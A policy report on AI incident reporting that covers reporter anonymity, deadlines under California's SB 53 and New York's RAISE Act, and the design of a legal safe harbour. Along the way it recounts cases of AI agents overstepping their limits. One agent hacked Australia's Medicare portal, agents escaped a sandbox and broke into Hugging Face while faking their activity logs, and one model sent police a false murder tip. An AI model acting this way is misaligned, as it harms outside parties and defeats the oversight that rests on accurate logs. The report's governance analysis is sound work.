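An employee's anonymity depends less on the size of the company than on how many people could have known about the event. A laboratory may employ thousands of people, but perhaps only eight saw a particular test. Singling out one of eight takes three bits of information. If the report mentions the night shift and only two of the eight were working then, one more detail that distinguishes those two is enough to identify the reporter.

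Removing the company's name does not protect the reporter from her manager, who will recognise the event immediately. He can also check the staff rota and the record of who opened the transcript, which outsiders cannot see. The receiver should therefore leave out her role, her shift and phrases that colleagues might recognise, and avoid writing in the first person. Even then, he has a good chance of identifying her if he wants to. Rules against retaliation matter more for her than de-identification does, because they still apply once he knows who she is.

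A laboratory can make a staff member who reports a near miss harder to identify by putting staff reports and alerts from its monitoring software in the same queue, without marking where each came from. If the software flags most unusual runs anyway, a report about one of them no longer implies that somebody on the team reported it. This works only for events that the software could plausibly have caught. If an engineer cancels a run because she dislikes the agent's plan, for example, she may be the only possible source.

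### Whether the public should know which company failed

A serious objection to concealing the source is that customers choosing a model, companies whose systems an agent has entered and voters deciding how to regulate AI have good reasons to want names. A company could also send an anonymous report to a shared body, claim to have been open and tell the public nothing. Google decided that Gemini's break-ins did not need public disclosure, because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it identified the targets as real. According to The Tribune, observers disputed this and called the break-ins a serious failure of containment. They could do so only because they knew which company was involved and what had happened.

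One reply is that a named public report and a de-identified shared one can both exist. This would fit the separate systems for learning and accountability that Wei and Heim suggest. The US agencies' October 2026 practices also include both kinds of disclosure. They call for laboratories to report voluntarily to government and to publish details, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

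De-identification works less well when a public report and a confidential one describe the same event, because anyone can match them. A company that has publicly admitted a break-in in May can't expect an anonymous account of it to stay anonymous. De-identification is therefore most useful for near misses that never left a laboratory's own systems. When an agent has reached an outsider, the company's name belongs in the public report, and whoever receives the confidential report can only try to protect its more candid technical details.

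## How quickly to report

It takes time to remove the clues to a report's source, and other laboratories can repeat the failure in the meantime. The company that had the failure, the "reporter" in this section, also needs time to find out what happened and to consult its lawyers. When people complain that a company took too long, they may mean any of three delays:

- the detection delay, from the event until the company notices it
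- the notice delay, from detection until the company tells whoever the event affected
- the sharing delay, from detection until other laboratories get an account they can learn from

A near miss that never left the company's own systems has no notice delay, because it affected nobody outside.

### A false murder tip and a hacked health portal

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the street named on the page. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, stopped the automated testing process behind it, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam, so no homicide investigator had seen it. Anthropic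 published its account on 9 October.

The other case began on 19 June, Australian time, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

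| | Philadelphia | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Detection delay | 72 days | Up to 54 days |
| Notice delay | 9 days | At least 29 days |
| Sharing delay | 11 days, until Anthropic's account | At least 42 days, until the prime minister's announcement |
| Event to notice | 81 days | 83 days |

The Philadelphia police and the Australian agency waited almost equally long, but for different reasons. In Philadelphia, nearly 90% of the wait passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, in a statement quoted by The Pulse of NH in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

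In the Medicare case, at least a third of the wait came after OpenAI had recorded the breach. During those weeks, the agency did not know about a hole in the portal that OpenAI had already found. OpenAI explained in its email that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. An attacker might have found the same method. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

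Sending a notice doesn't guarantee that the right person reads it. At 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A rule that requires notice "as soon as possible" should therefore also require the company to reach a named person and get an acknowledgement.

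The delays for notifying an affected organisation and for sharing the lesson can interfere with each other. If a company shares the lesson too soon, the organisation may learn of its own problem from the news, possibly before it has fixed the vulnerability. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The Philadelphia police learned that Anthropic was about to publish and issued their own statement first.

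### What the deadlines cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

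New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It allows 72 hours for reporting, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed 15 days, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, but negotiators kept the shorter period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a 24-hour rule like California's.

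SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft exchange, would set separate deadlines for different recipients. Axios lists most of these deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a "credible" data exposure.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts it | Near misses | Tests and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Discovery | Only certain cases in which a model deceives its developer | Covered if the event is a critical safety incident |
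| RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | For the 72 hours, determining that an incident occurred (version signed in December 2025); for the 24 hours, discovery | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| SAFE draft: affected organisations | As soon as possible | Not stated in Axios's summary | Certain kinds | Covered, even if the company thought the target was simulated |
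| SAFE draft: customers | 72 hours | A "credible" exposure of data | Not the purpose of this notice | As above |
| SAFE draft: the exchange | Four business days for a confidential report | Not stated in Axios's summary | Certain kinds | As above |
| SAFE draft: the public | 30 days for a preliminary report, subject to legal, security and investigative limits | Not stated in Axios's summary | Where appropriate | As above |
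| SAFE draft: follow-up | 90 days for an update on the fix | Not stated in Axios's summary | Certain kinds | As above |

The EU's AI Act sets reporting duties, and the EU also has a *Code of Practice* (2025) for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. But the EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers, so they do little to speed up that sharing.

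### The event that starts the deadline

The event that starts the reporting period can matter as much as the number of days allowed. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025, under which the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Suppose an engineer notices a strange outgoing request, and the company concludes ten days later that it was a critical safety incident. New York's deadline would then fall 13 days after the engineer noticed the request. If California treats the engineer's observation as the discovery, its 15-day deadline would fall only two days after New York's.

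A company can also delay the deadline by putting off its determination. Starting the reporting period at the first reasonable suspicion would prevent this but produce more false alarms. These would be little burden if the first report were short and the company could withdraw it without penalty.

None of these deadlines limits the detection delay. If both companies had met a 72-hour notice rule, the Philadelphia police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81, and the Australian agency after 57 instead of 83. Halving the detection delay, with the notice delay unchanged, would have cut the totals to 45 and 56 days. Faster detection would therefore have helped Philadelphia far more than a strict deadline, and would have helped Australia about as much.

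A deadline that starts at discovery can reward a company for not looking for problems. The FAA's waiver addresses this by starting the pilot's ten-day reporting period when the pilot became aware of the violation or should have become aware of it. A similar rule for laboratories would need a standard for how soon a company should search its logs. Without one, "should have known" would be hard to apply to a single tip among hundreds of millions of transcripts.

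OpenAI has suggested a more direct remedy, in which California would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Its examples are conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information. The word "could" means the monitoring would cover some near misses, but a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to report what they find.

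### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

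The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises. It includes:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage
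- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

Only the last kind can occur without injury or damage. It is also the closest match to the Hugging Face breach, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But someone still has to decide whether the deception showed a "materially" higher risk of a catastrophe, and a company can reasonably decide that it did not.

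*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) traces the gap to a political compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it could trigger a reporting duty in several ways. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and no court or agency ever had to interpret it.

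The Philadelphia tip would not have to be reported, even under a much lower threshold for harm, if the model was too small. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. For models below that threshold, the law encourages reports but does not require them. Yet a small model with web access was able to send false evidence to a police website. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that computing power is a poor measure of the risk from agents, and that a law should consider their autonomy, their tools and where people use them.

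### Should near misses be mandatory?

GovAI's brief recommends that the US states and the EU extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Future events could reveal an important safety failure without anyone having to report it. A mandate would also keep a laboratory that reports a problem from looking worse than rivals that have the same problem but stay silent.

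The main argument against a mandate is that nobody can enforce it for events that leave no trace outside the company. California can fine a large developer up to 1 million dollars per violation for failing to report, according to National Law Review. The invented example at the start of this report used the same fine, and the laboratory in it stood to lose 110,000 dollars by reporting a near miss. With those figures, reporting is financially worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 11%. Random audits of logs might raise the chance that high, but a legal duty alone probably would not.

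A mandate also needs a narrow definition. Two laboratories could run identical tests and apply the federal wording honestly, yet one could report three events and the other 400. A fine for under-reporting would push both towards 400, and the receiver would then have to find the three that matter. The record of American hospitals suggests that companies may widely ignore a duty to report even when someone has been hurt.

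Matias and Zhang say that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend systems that make reporting less burdensome. They also say that developers of open models often can't see what happens after others download the models. A reporting duty that covered only developers would miss those events, so Matias and Zhang want it to cover the companies that deploy the models too.

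GovAI's brief recommends pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports as well as mandatory reporting. The two proposals suit different events. A mandate is easiest to justify when luck or an outsider stopped the agent, because an outsider, such as the maintainer who turned away malicious code, may have a record and can expose a company that stays silent. When an internal filter stopped the agent, and until auditors can check the logs, protected voluntary reporting is likely to produce more detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, leaves room for such changes. It describes the law as a first step and says California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

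### What a fast report gets wrong

Anthropic's first disclosure in July shows that a fast report can be incomplete. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and about a week later published findings that described three incidents, the earliest from April. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while gathering material for an outside investigator, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

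The July account was therefore wrong about both the number of incidents and when they began. Another laboratory that relied on it might have searched its own logs only from April. But the account was right about the main lesson, that test environments believed to be closed were connected to the internet. Waiting for the complete count would have kept that lesson from other laboratories for weeks.

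Early reports also contain guesses. An engineer may write on the first day that a colleague forgot to close a network port, and learn on the fifth that a supplier's update had reopened it. A court may later order the company to produce the first version, which blames the colleague. A lawyer who reviews the draft will remove the guess, but the review takes days and may also remove the detail about the port, which other laboratories need.

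Speed also makes de-identification harder. With only six likely sources, the receiver has to check each combination of details against what outsiders know, and it can't do that properly in an afternoon. A quick warning shows roughly when the company detected the event, and readers may remember which laboratory suddenly suspended its tests that week.

The risk of waiting to report depends on how often other laboratories have the same failure. In the invented example from the discussion of delayed publication, each of five other laboratories has a 2% chance per week of repeating the failure, which gives 0.1 repeats per week on average across the five. At that rate, an average of about 0.43 repeats would occur during a 30-day wait for a reliable analysis, and about 1.3 during a 90-day wait.

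Now suppose the laboratory sends a warning after four days, with a 30% chance that it identifies the wrong cause, and a correct analysis after 30. If a correct warning stops all repeats and a wrong one stops none, the expected number is:

0.1 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 26/7 ≈ 0.17

This is about 60% fewer repeats than with the analysis alone, but there is a 30% chance that five laboratories spend time fixing the wrong thing. That risk is worth taking for a failure that could do serious damage. If the worst likely result is an unwanted purchase, it may be better to wait.

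### A short warning first, an analysis later

A laboratory can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by leaving the cause out of its first message. If its agent reached the internet through a server meant only for software downloads, the laboratory could describe that route, ask others to test their own servers, and say that the cause is still unknown. This warning doesn't need a transcript, model name or test date. The full report, with all eight fields, can follow once engineers have reproduced the failure and the receiver has removed details that could identify the laboratory.

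SAFE's draft has both steps, with a confidential report within four business days and a preliminary public account within 30. The state laws mostly have only the first. California's form covers little more than the date, a short plain statement, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but SB 53 does not require one. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same option in New York.

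The state laws also do not give other laboratories a prompt warning. California may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list other developers as recipients. They can read an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027. If a failure is reported just after one summary, it could be almost a year before the next is published. New York's annual reports begin in 2028. A voluntary exchange would therefore have to provide the fast warning, even where a state already receives the report.

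Companies will send quick warnings only if an honest mistake in one can't easily be used against them. The protection would have to cover a warning that turns out to be wrong, but it should not cover a statement the company knew was false. A later correction should not count as proof that the company lied. The analysis would also need separate protection, because by the time it is written, potential plaintiffs may have learned from the warning what to ask for.

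A laboratory could separate its first notice from its protected analysis, as Kentucky's courts allow hospitals to do. It would write the notice on the assumption that a court may read it, and keep opinions about causes for the analysis. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them that way. But California's attorney general, who can seek penalties under the law, may handle the same reports, and the body that receives reports in New York may pass them to that state's attorney general.

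An early warning can also be evidence of when the company discovered an incident, which is when its legal reporting period began. A company might delay the warning to give its lawyers more time before that period starts. Letting one short filing serve as both the warning and the legal report would remove some of that incentive. SB 53 already allows something similar, because California can designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard and accept compliance with it in place of its own. If that standard included a way to share reports with other laboratories, the company could warn them without weakening its position with the state.

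## Legal exposure and the design of a safe harbour

A near miss usually has no victim who could sue. But if a similar incident later causes harm, the report of the near miss can be used as evidence against the laboratory that wrote it. Suppose that in March an AI agent being tested by a laboratory reaches the internet through a server meant for software downloads and tries a leaked password on a payroll company's website. The password has expired, so the login fails, and the laboratory sends its rivals a frank report. In August another of its agents gets into the payroll company's systems and copies staff records. The March report is now strong evidence that the laboratory knew its agents could reach the internet.

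The payroll company could demand the near-miss report in a lawsuit. Regulators and prosecutors could use it, investors could argue that the laboratory had hidden a known risk, and a customer whose data appears in it could claim breach of contract. Journalists could request a copy from any agency that holds one, and competition authorities could ask what other information the laboratories had shared with each other. US law blocks some of these uses, but mostly for information about cyberattacks.

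### Lawsuits and lawyer-led investigations

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames discovery for much of companies' silence. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, and eight years later companies still don't contribute as he had hoped. Honest accounts of what went wrong would make AI safer, but plaintiffs' lawyers also want them. He points to a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor knows the field well, but we can't tell from his experience how much of the silence is due to fear of lawsuits and how much to other reasons, such as embarrassment or workload.

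The US has no privilege specifically for AI incident reports, so companies rely on two general protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule covers documents a company prepares because it expects litigation. National Law Review notes that the federal practices of October 2026 do not address privilege, and advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. McGregor similarly suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements.

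A report is not privileged just because a company hired a lawyer. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because it would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Mandiant already worked for the bank, which had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. After a breach in 2013, the retailer Target ran an ordinary investigation and a separate one for its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

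Near-miss reports are closer to Capital One's document than to Target's, because their main purpose is to help engineers. Sharing them further weakens their legal protection. A company that gives a rival a privileged communication usually loses the privilege, and most federal appeals courts have held that giving one to a government agency also lets private plaintiffs obtain it. Work-product protection is harder to lose, but it can end if the document goes to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on.

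Lawyer-led investigation also reduces what engineers elsewhere can learn. If the lawyers release only a requirement, such as "block outgoing traffic from download servers", nobody outside finds out how the agent discovered the route. Writing two separate documents, as hospitals in Kentucky do, would limit the loss.

Repairing a fault carries less legal risk than writing about it. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective, but they can still demand the documents about the repair.

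### Regulators, prosecutors and public records

According to the text on Counsel Stack, California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but officials need only "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report to other agencies. The reporting section sets no limit on using the report in an enforcement case or a lawsuit. It is stricter about summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which only officials with a specific need to know may see.

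The exemption covers reports of a "critical safety incident". A laboratory that voluntarily reports an ordinary near miss may therefore have to rely on another exemption, such as one for trade secrets. If the state forwards a report to a federal agency, that agency applies federal records law, which exempts confidential commercial information but not everything that could embarrass a company.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for clear confidentiality rules and for states to share more with the federal government. Both aims are reasonable, but each additional agency that receives a report could use it against the company that filed it. The paper also suggests letting companies anonymise and aggregate reports, so that a company isn't punished for finding a problem. This would help with large numbers of minor events but would remove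 most of the detail from a report of a serious one.

Federal hacking law punishes intentional unauthorised access, so prosecutors would find it hard to convict a company over access by an AI agent that its managers had not expected. A candid report could help them by recording that managers had expected the agent to attempt it. American companies, unlike individuals, can't refuse to hand over documents on the ground that they are incriminating, and a confidentiality agreement between laboratories would not prevent a subpoena from a grand jury, the body that decides whether to bring serious federal charges.

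### Investors and customers

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, as Hoefer mentions. Investors who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the company's registration statement leaves out an important fact and so misleads them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a laboratory told investors that its test controls were reliable while its confidential reports described agents getting past them, the reports would be useful evidence for those investors. Federal securities law has a safe harbour for honest forecasts, but it doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering.

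Removing the laboratory's name from the shared version would not help in such a case, because investors would ask for the original. A reporting law also should not let a company hide a major risk from people buying its shares. The company can describe the risk to those buyers without publishing the engineers' analysis.

Contracts are a more practical obstacle. An agent's transcript may contain a customer's code, which the laboratory has promised to keep secret. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not change contracts or trade-secret rights. A laboratory that wants to share transcripts must remove the customer's material or get permission to share it, preferably in the original contract.

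### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is US law's closest equivalent to a general safe harbour for companies that exchange technical warnings. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with other companies or the government for a cybersecurity purpose. The company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

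Sharing a cyber threat indicator does not break antitrust law, and state and local records laws can't force the indicator's release. A state that receives an indicator may use it when writing cybersecurity rules, but not to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activity. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss any lawsuit over the sharing or receipt of an indicator. Sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive privilege.

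The bar on lawsuits covers the act of sharing, not the failure that the company describes. The payroll company could not sue the laboratory for warning its rivals in March, but it could sue over the August break-in. With a few exceptions, the bar covers reports to the federal government only if they go through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a laboratory that emails NIST or the NSA instead may not be protected. The government may also use indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including hacking.

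The Act may cover AI failures with no attacker, depending on what the company shares. Its definition of an indicator includes information needed to describe a security vulnerability, which is a feature of software or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A hole in a download server fits this definition, whether a criminal or a test agent found it. The method that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face probably fits too.

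If a model files a real visa application because the practice form failed to load, it has not defeated a security control, so the Act probably would not cover a report of the event. Even when an incident does qualify, the Act probably would not cover much of what other laboratories want to know, such as how the operator worded the task and why staff missed the first alarm. A court would have to decide the borderline cases, and a cautious lawyer would assume that only the description of the vulnerability is safe to share.

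McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, because the institutions for security data already exist and the politics are easier. This would also make the best use of the 2015 Act. But it would leave out ordinary misbehaviour, for which companies have the least protection.

### Sharing without forming a cartel

The Act's antitrust exemption has the same limits as the rest of the Act, and it excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, and exchanging customer lists or competitive plans. Laboratories that share safety information the Act does not cover rely on general antitrust law. Courts applying that law usually judge an exchange of information by its effect on competition, and a technical account of how an agent left a test environment should have very little effect on it.

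The decisions laboratories make after reading the reports carry more legal risk. If all six agree to delay a type of agent for three months, a customer could argue that competitors had restricted supply, even if their motive was safety. There is no agreement to challenge when each laboratory simply tightens security on its own servers. An independent receiver can reduce the risk by publishing recommendations that each laboratory accepts or rejects on its own.

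The Frontier Model Forum designed its information exchange partly to comply with antitrust law. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations or detection systems. This makes it harder for them to use a rival's failure for product research. The Forum also acknowledges that fear of penalties, lawsuits and competitive harm quickly reduces the value of sharing, so clearer legal protection is still needed alongside its private agreement.

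### An Act that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act was in force in mid-November 2026, but only until 11 December (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Congress originally passed it for ten years. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). In February Congress renewed it retroactively to the original expiry date (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). That protected companies that had kept sharing during a lapse, but they could not have known at the time that it would happen.

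The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities, depends on the Act's protections. An AI reporting scheme would have the same weakness if it relied on a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

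### The European position

The EU offers confidentiality more readily than immunity. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and officials must protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) allows authorities to share this information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. A report sent to the AI Office might therefore reach an American regulator.

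The 2022 cybersecurity directive NIS2 comes closer to a safe harbour. Any organisation may voluntarily report a near miss to national authorities, and doing so must not create additional obligations for it. But the directive covers only events that could have compromised data or computer services, so it has a gap similar to the one in the American Act.

Lawsuits may become a greater concern in Europe. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can still protect trade secrets. In competition investigations by the Commission, advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged, so the American habit of routing everything through them gives less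 protection.

### A model safe harbour

A safe harbour has to protect the new information that a report creates without also hiding evidence that existed before. The following eight clauses are one way to do that:

1. The rule covers any company that develops, tests or runs AI agents, together with its staff and contractors, when the company reports a near miss or control incident to an approved receiver.
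2. The company sends a short warning within four business days of having good reason to suspect the event, or of when reasonable monitoring would have given it one. A full report follows within 30 days.
3. The report includes everything important that the company knows, including earlier warnings. The company corrects errors within ten days of discovering them, and an honest error does not end the protection.
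4. The company tells any outsider whom the agent affected or tried to attack within the same four business days.
5. The company fixes the cause and tests the fix within 90 days, or agrees a later date with the receiver. A second event from a cause it left unrepaired receives no protection.
6. A company that consciously disregarded a serious risk can still be penalised for the event. A crime by the company, a knowingly false report or the destruction of records ends all protection.
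7. For a near miss, regulators impose no penalty, nobody can use the report in court, and nobody can obtain it through discovery or a records request. For an incident that harmed an outsider, only the analysis written for the receiver keeps its protection from courts and records requests, and penalties remain possible.
8. The rule protects no log, transcript, software setting, email or other record that the company would have made anyway, and nothing that a witness remembers.

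If a dispute arises, a regulator or court should decide whether a company meets these conditions, and the company should have to prove that it does. The receiver should not decide, because it would then have to judge the companies whose trust it needs. It could instead give each company a dated receipt to produce in a dispute.

Clause 7 combines three forms of protection, which lawmakers could also offer separately.

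| Form of protection | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | A fine or suspension over the reported event | Private lawsuits, and a finding that the company broke a rule | The FAA's waiver for pilots |
| No use in court | The report itself as evidence | Opponents reading it and looking for the same facts elsewhere | A 2002 law on voluntary reports about critical infrastructure |
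| No disclosure | Opponents obtaining the report | Proof from logs, witnesses and outside records | The 2005 Act for patient safety |

A company that acted recklessly loses only the waiver of penalties, because losing every protection would give it a strong reason to stay silent. The FAA treats a pilot who deliberately broke a rule in much the same way. A company that hides the important part of an event loses more than the waiver, because it has withheld the information that the protection was meant to obtain for other laboratories.

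### Why the facts stay open

As with medical records, copying evidence into a protected report should not shield it from disclosure. American law already distinguishes a communication from the facts it describes. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employee's statement to a company lawyer can be privileged, but that the employee can't refuse to say what happened just because she told the lawyer about it.

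Clause 8 applies the same principle. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 has a similar test, which protects supporting records only if a company created them solely to make a report. A laboratory keeps an agent's log to monitor the agent, so the log is not protected and stays available. A page in which an engineer suggests three possible causes is protected, because the engineer wrote it only at the request of the report's receiver.

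Lawmakers could go further and exclude any evidence found with the help of the report. The trial of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, suggests why this would be hard to apply. Congress had compelled him to give televised testimony under immunity, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because that testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. If a similar rule protected laboratories, an injured person might have to prove that every witness had avoided an anonymised report that much of the industry had read.

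### Two laboratories with the same near miss

In the example that opened this section, suppose an engineer notices the March attempt two days after it happened. The laboratory warns the receiver and the payroll company the next day, files a full report in three weeks, and closes the route through the download server. The engineer had used a setup common across the industry. The event qualifies for the safe harbour, so no regulator penalises the laboratory for it.

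When an agent breaks in by another route in August, the payroll company sues. It can't obtain the March report, but it can obtain the agent's transcript and the server settings, use the notice it received in March, and check its own record of the failed login. Its lawyers can also ask the laboratory's staff under oath whether they knew in March that agents could get out. The lawyers have a good chance of proving that the laboratory knew, but they won't see the engineer's comment in the report that the whole test design was too loose.

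A second laboratory has the same near miss, but an alarm had warned its head of testing about the server in January. He understood the danger but muted the alarm because a repair would have delayed a launch. Nobody reports the attempt in March. The laboratory files a report in May, the day after a journalist calls, and leaves out the January alarm.

The laboratory filed this report too late and knowingly left information out, so the report has no protection. The payroll company's lawyers could use it to show what the laboratory tried to hide. If the laboratory had reported everything in March, regulators could still have penalised it for recklessness, but the report could not have been used in court.

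### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour can produce information that would not otherwise exist. If an engineer would never have written an analysis without legal protection, protecting it takes little away from a plaintiff. Near misses usually injure no one at the time, so there is usually no plaintiff to lose anything, and other laboratories gain a chance to repair the same fault before it hurts someone.

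The present rules also favour companies that stay silent. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than a less cooperative one. A duty to report does little to correct this for near misses that leave no trace outside the company.

In September 2026, GovAI proposed pilot safe harbours alongside mandatory reporting, independent investigations of serious events, rules on which data companies must preserve, and checks that companies make the repairs they promise. Investigators would then not depend on the protected report for the facts. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also suggested protecting companies from liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme.

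### The case against, and how well the replies hold up

Injured people may lose evidence even if the underlying facts remain open to them. A person can request a log only if she suspects that it exists, and a small company can't search millions of transcripts for the relevant one. With an engineer's analysis, the injured person's lawyer would know where to look. The duty to notify outsiders helps the payroll company, but not someone harmed by a different agent a year later through the same weakness.

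Competition law has an arrangement that treats victims better than a privilege does. The first member of a cartel to confess to the US Department of Justice can escape prosecution, but it must make amends to its victims. If it also helps the victims with their lawsuits, it pays only for the harm it caused, instead of three times the harm caused by the whole cartel. A laboratory whose agent has harmed someone could receive a similar reduction in punitive damages for handing over evidence. Such a reduction suits incidents with known victims better than a privilege, so lawmakers could offer it alongside the narrower protection in clause 7.

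Companies might also file reports to gain immunity. A laboratory that expects trouble could file hundreds of vague reports, then claim protection for whichever event later becomes important. The requirements for complete disclosure and a tested repair make this harder, and clause 8 keeps ordinary records out of the protected file. Companies would still be tempted to write as much as possible "for the receiver". Courts in Kentucky spent years deciding which hospital records qualified for similar protection, and AI companies can afford longer disputes.

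Any reduction in liability can weaken a laboratory's incentive to be careful. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs 500,000 dollars and lowers the chance of a 10-million-dollar accident by ten percentage points. If victims would win compensation in 60% of cases, the safeguard saves the laboratory 600,000 dollars in expected payments, which is more than it costs. If the safe harbour lowers that share to 45%, the saving falls to 450,000 dollars, and the laboratory has a reason not to buy the safeguard.

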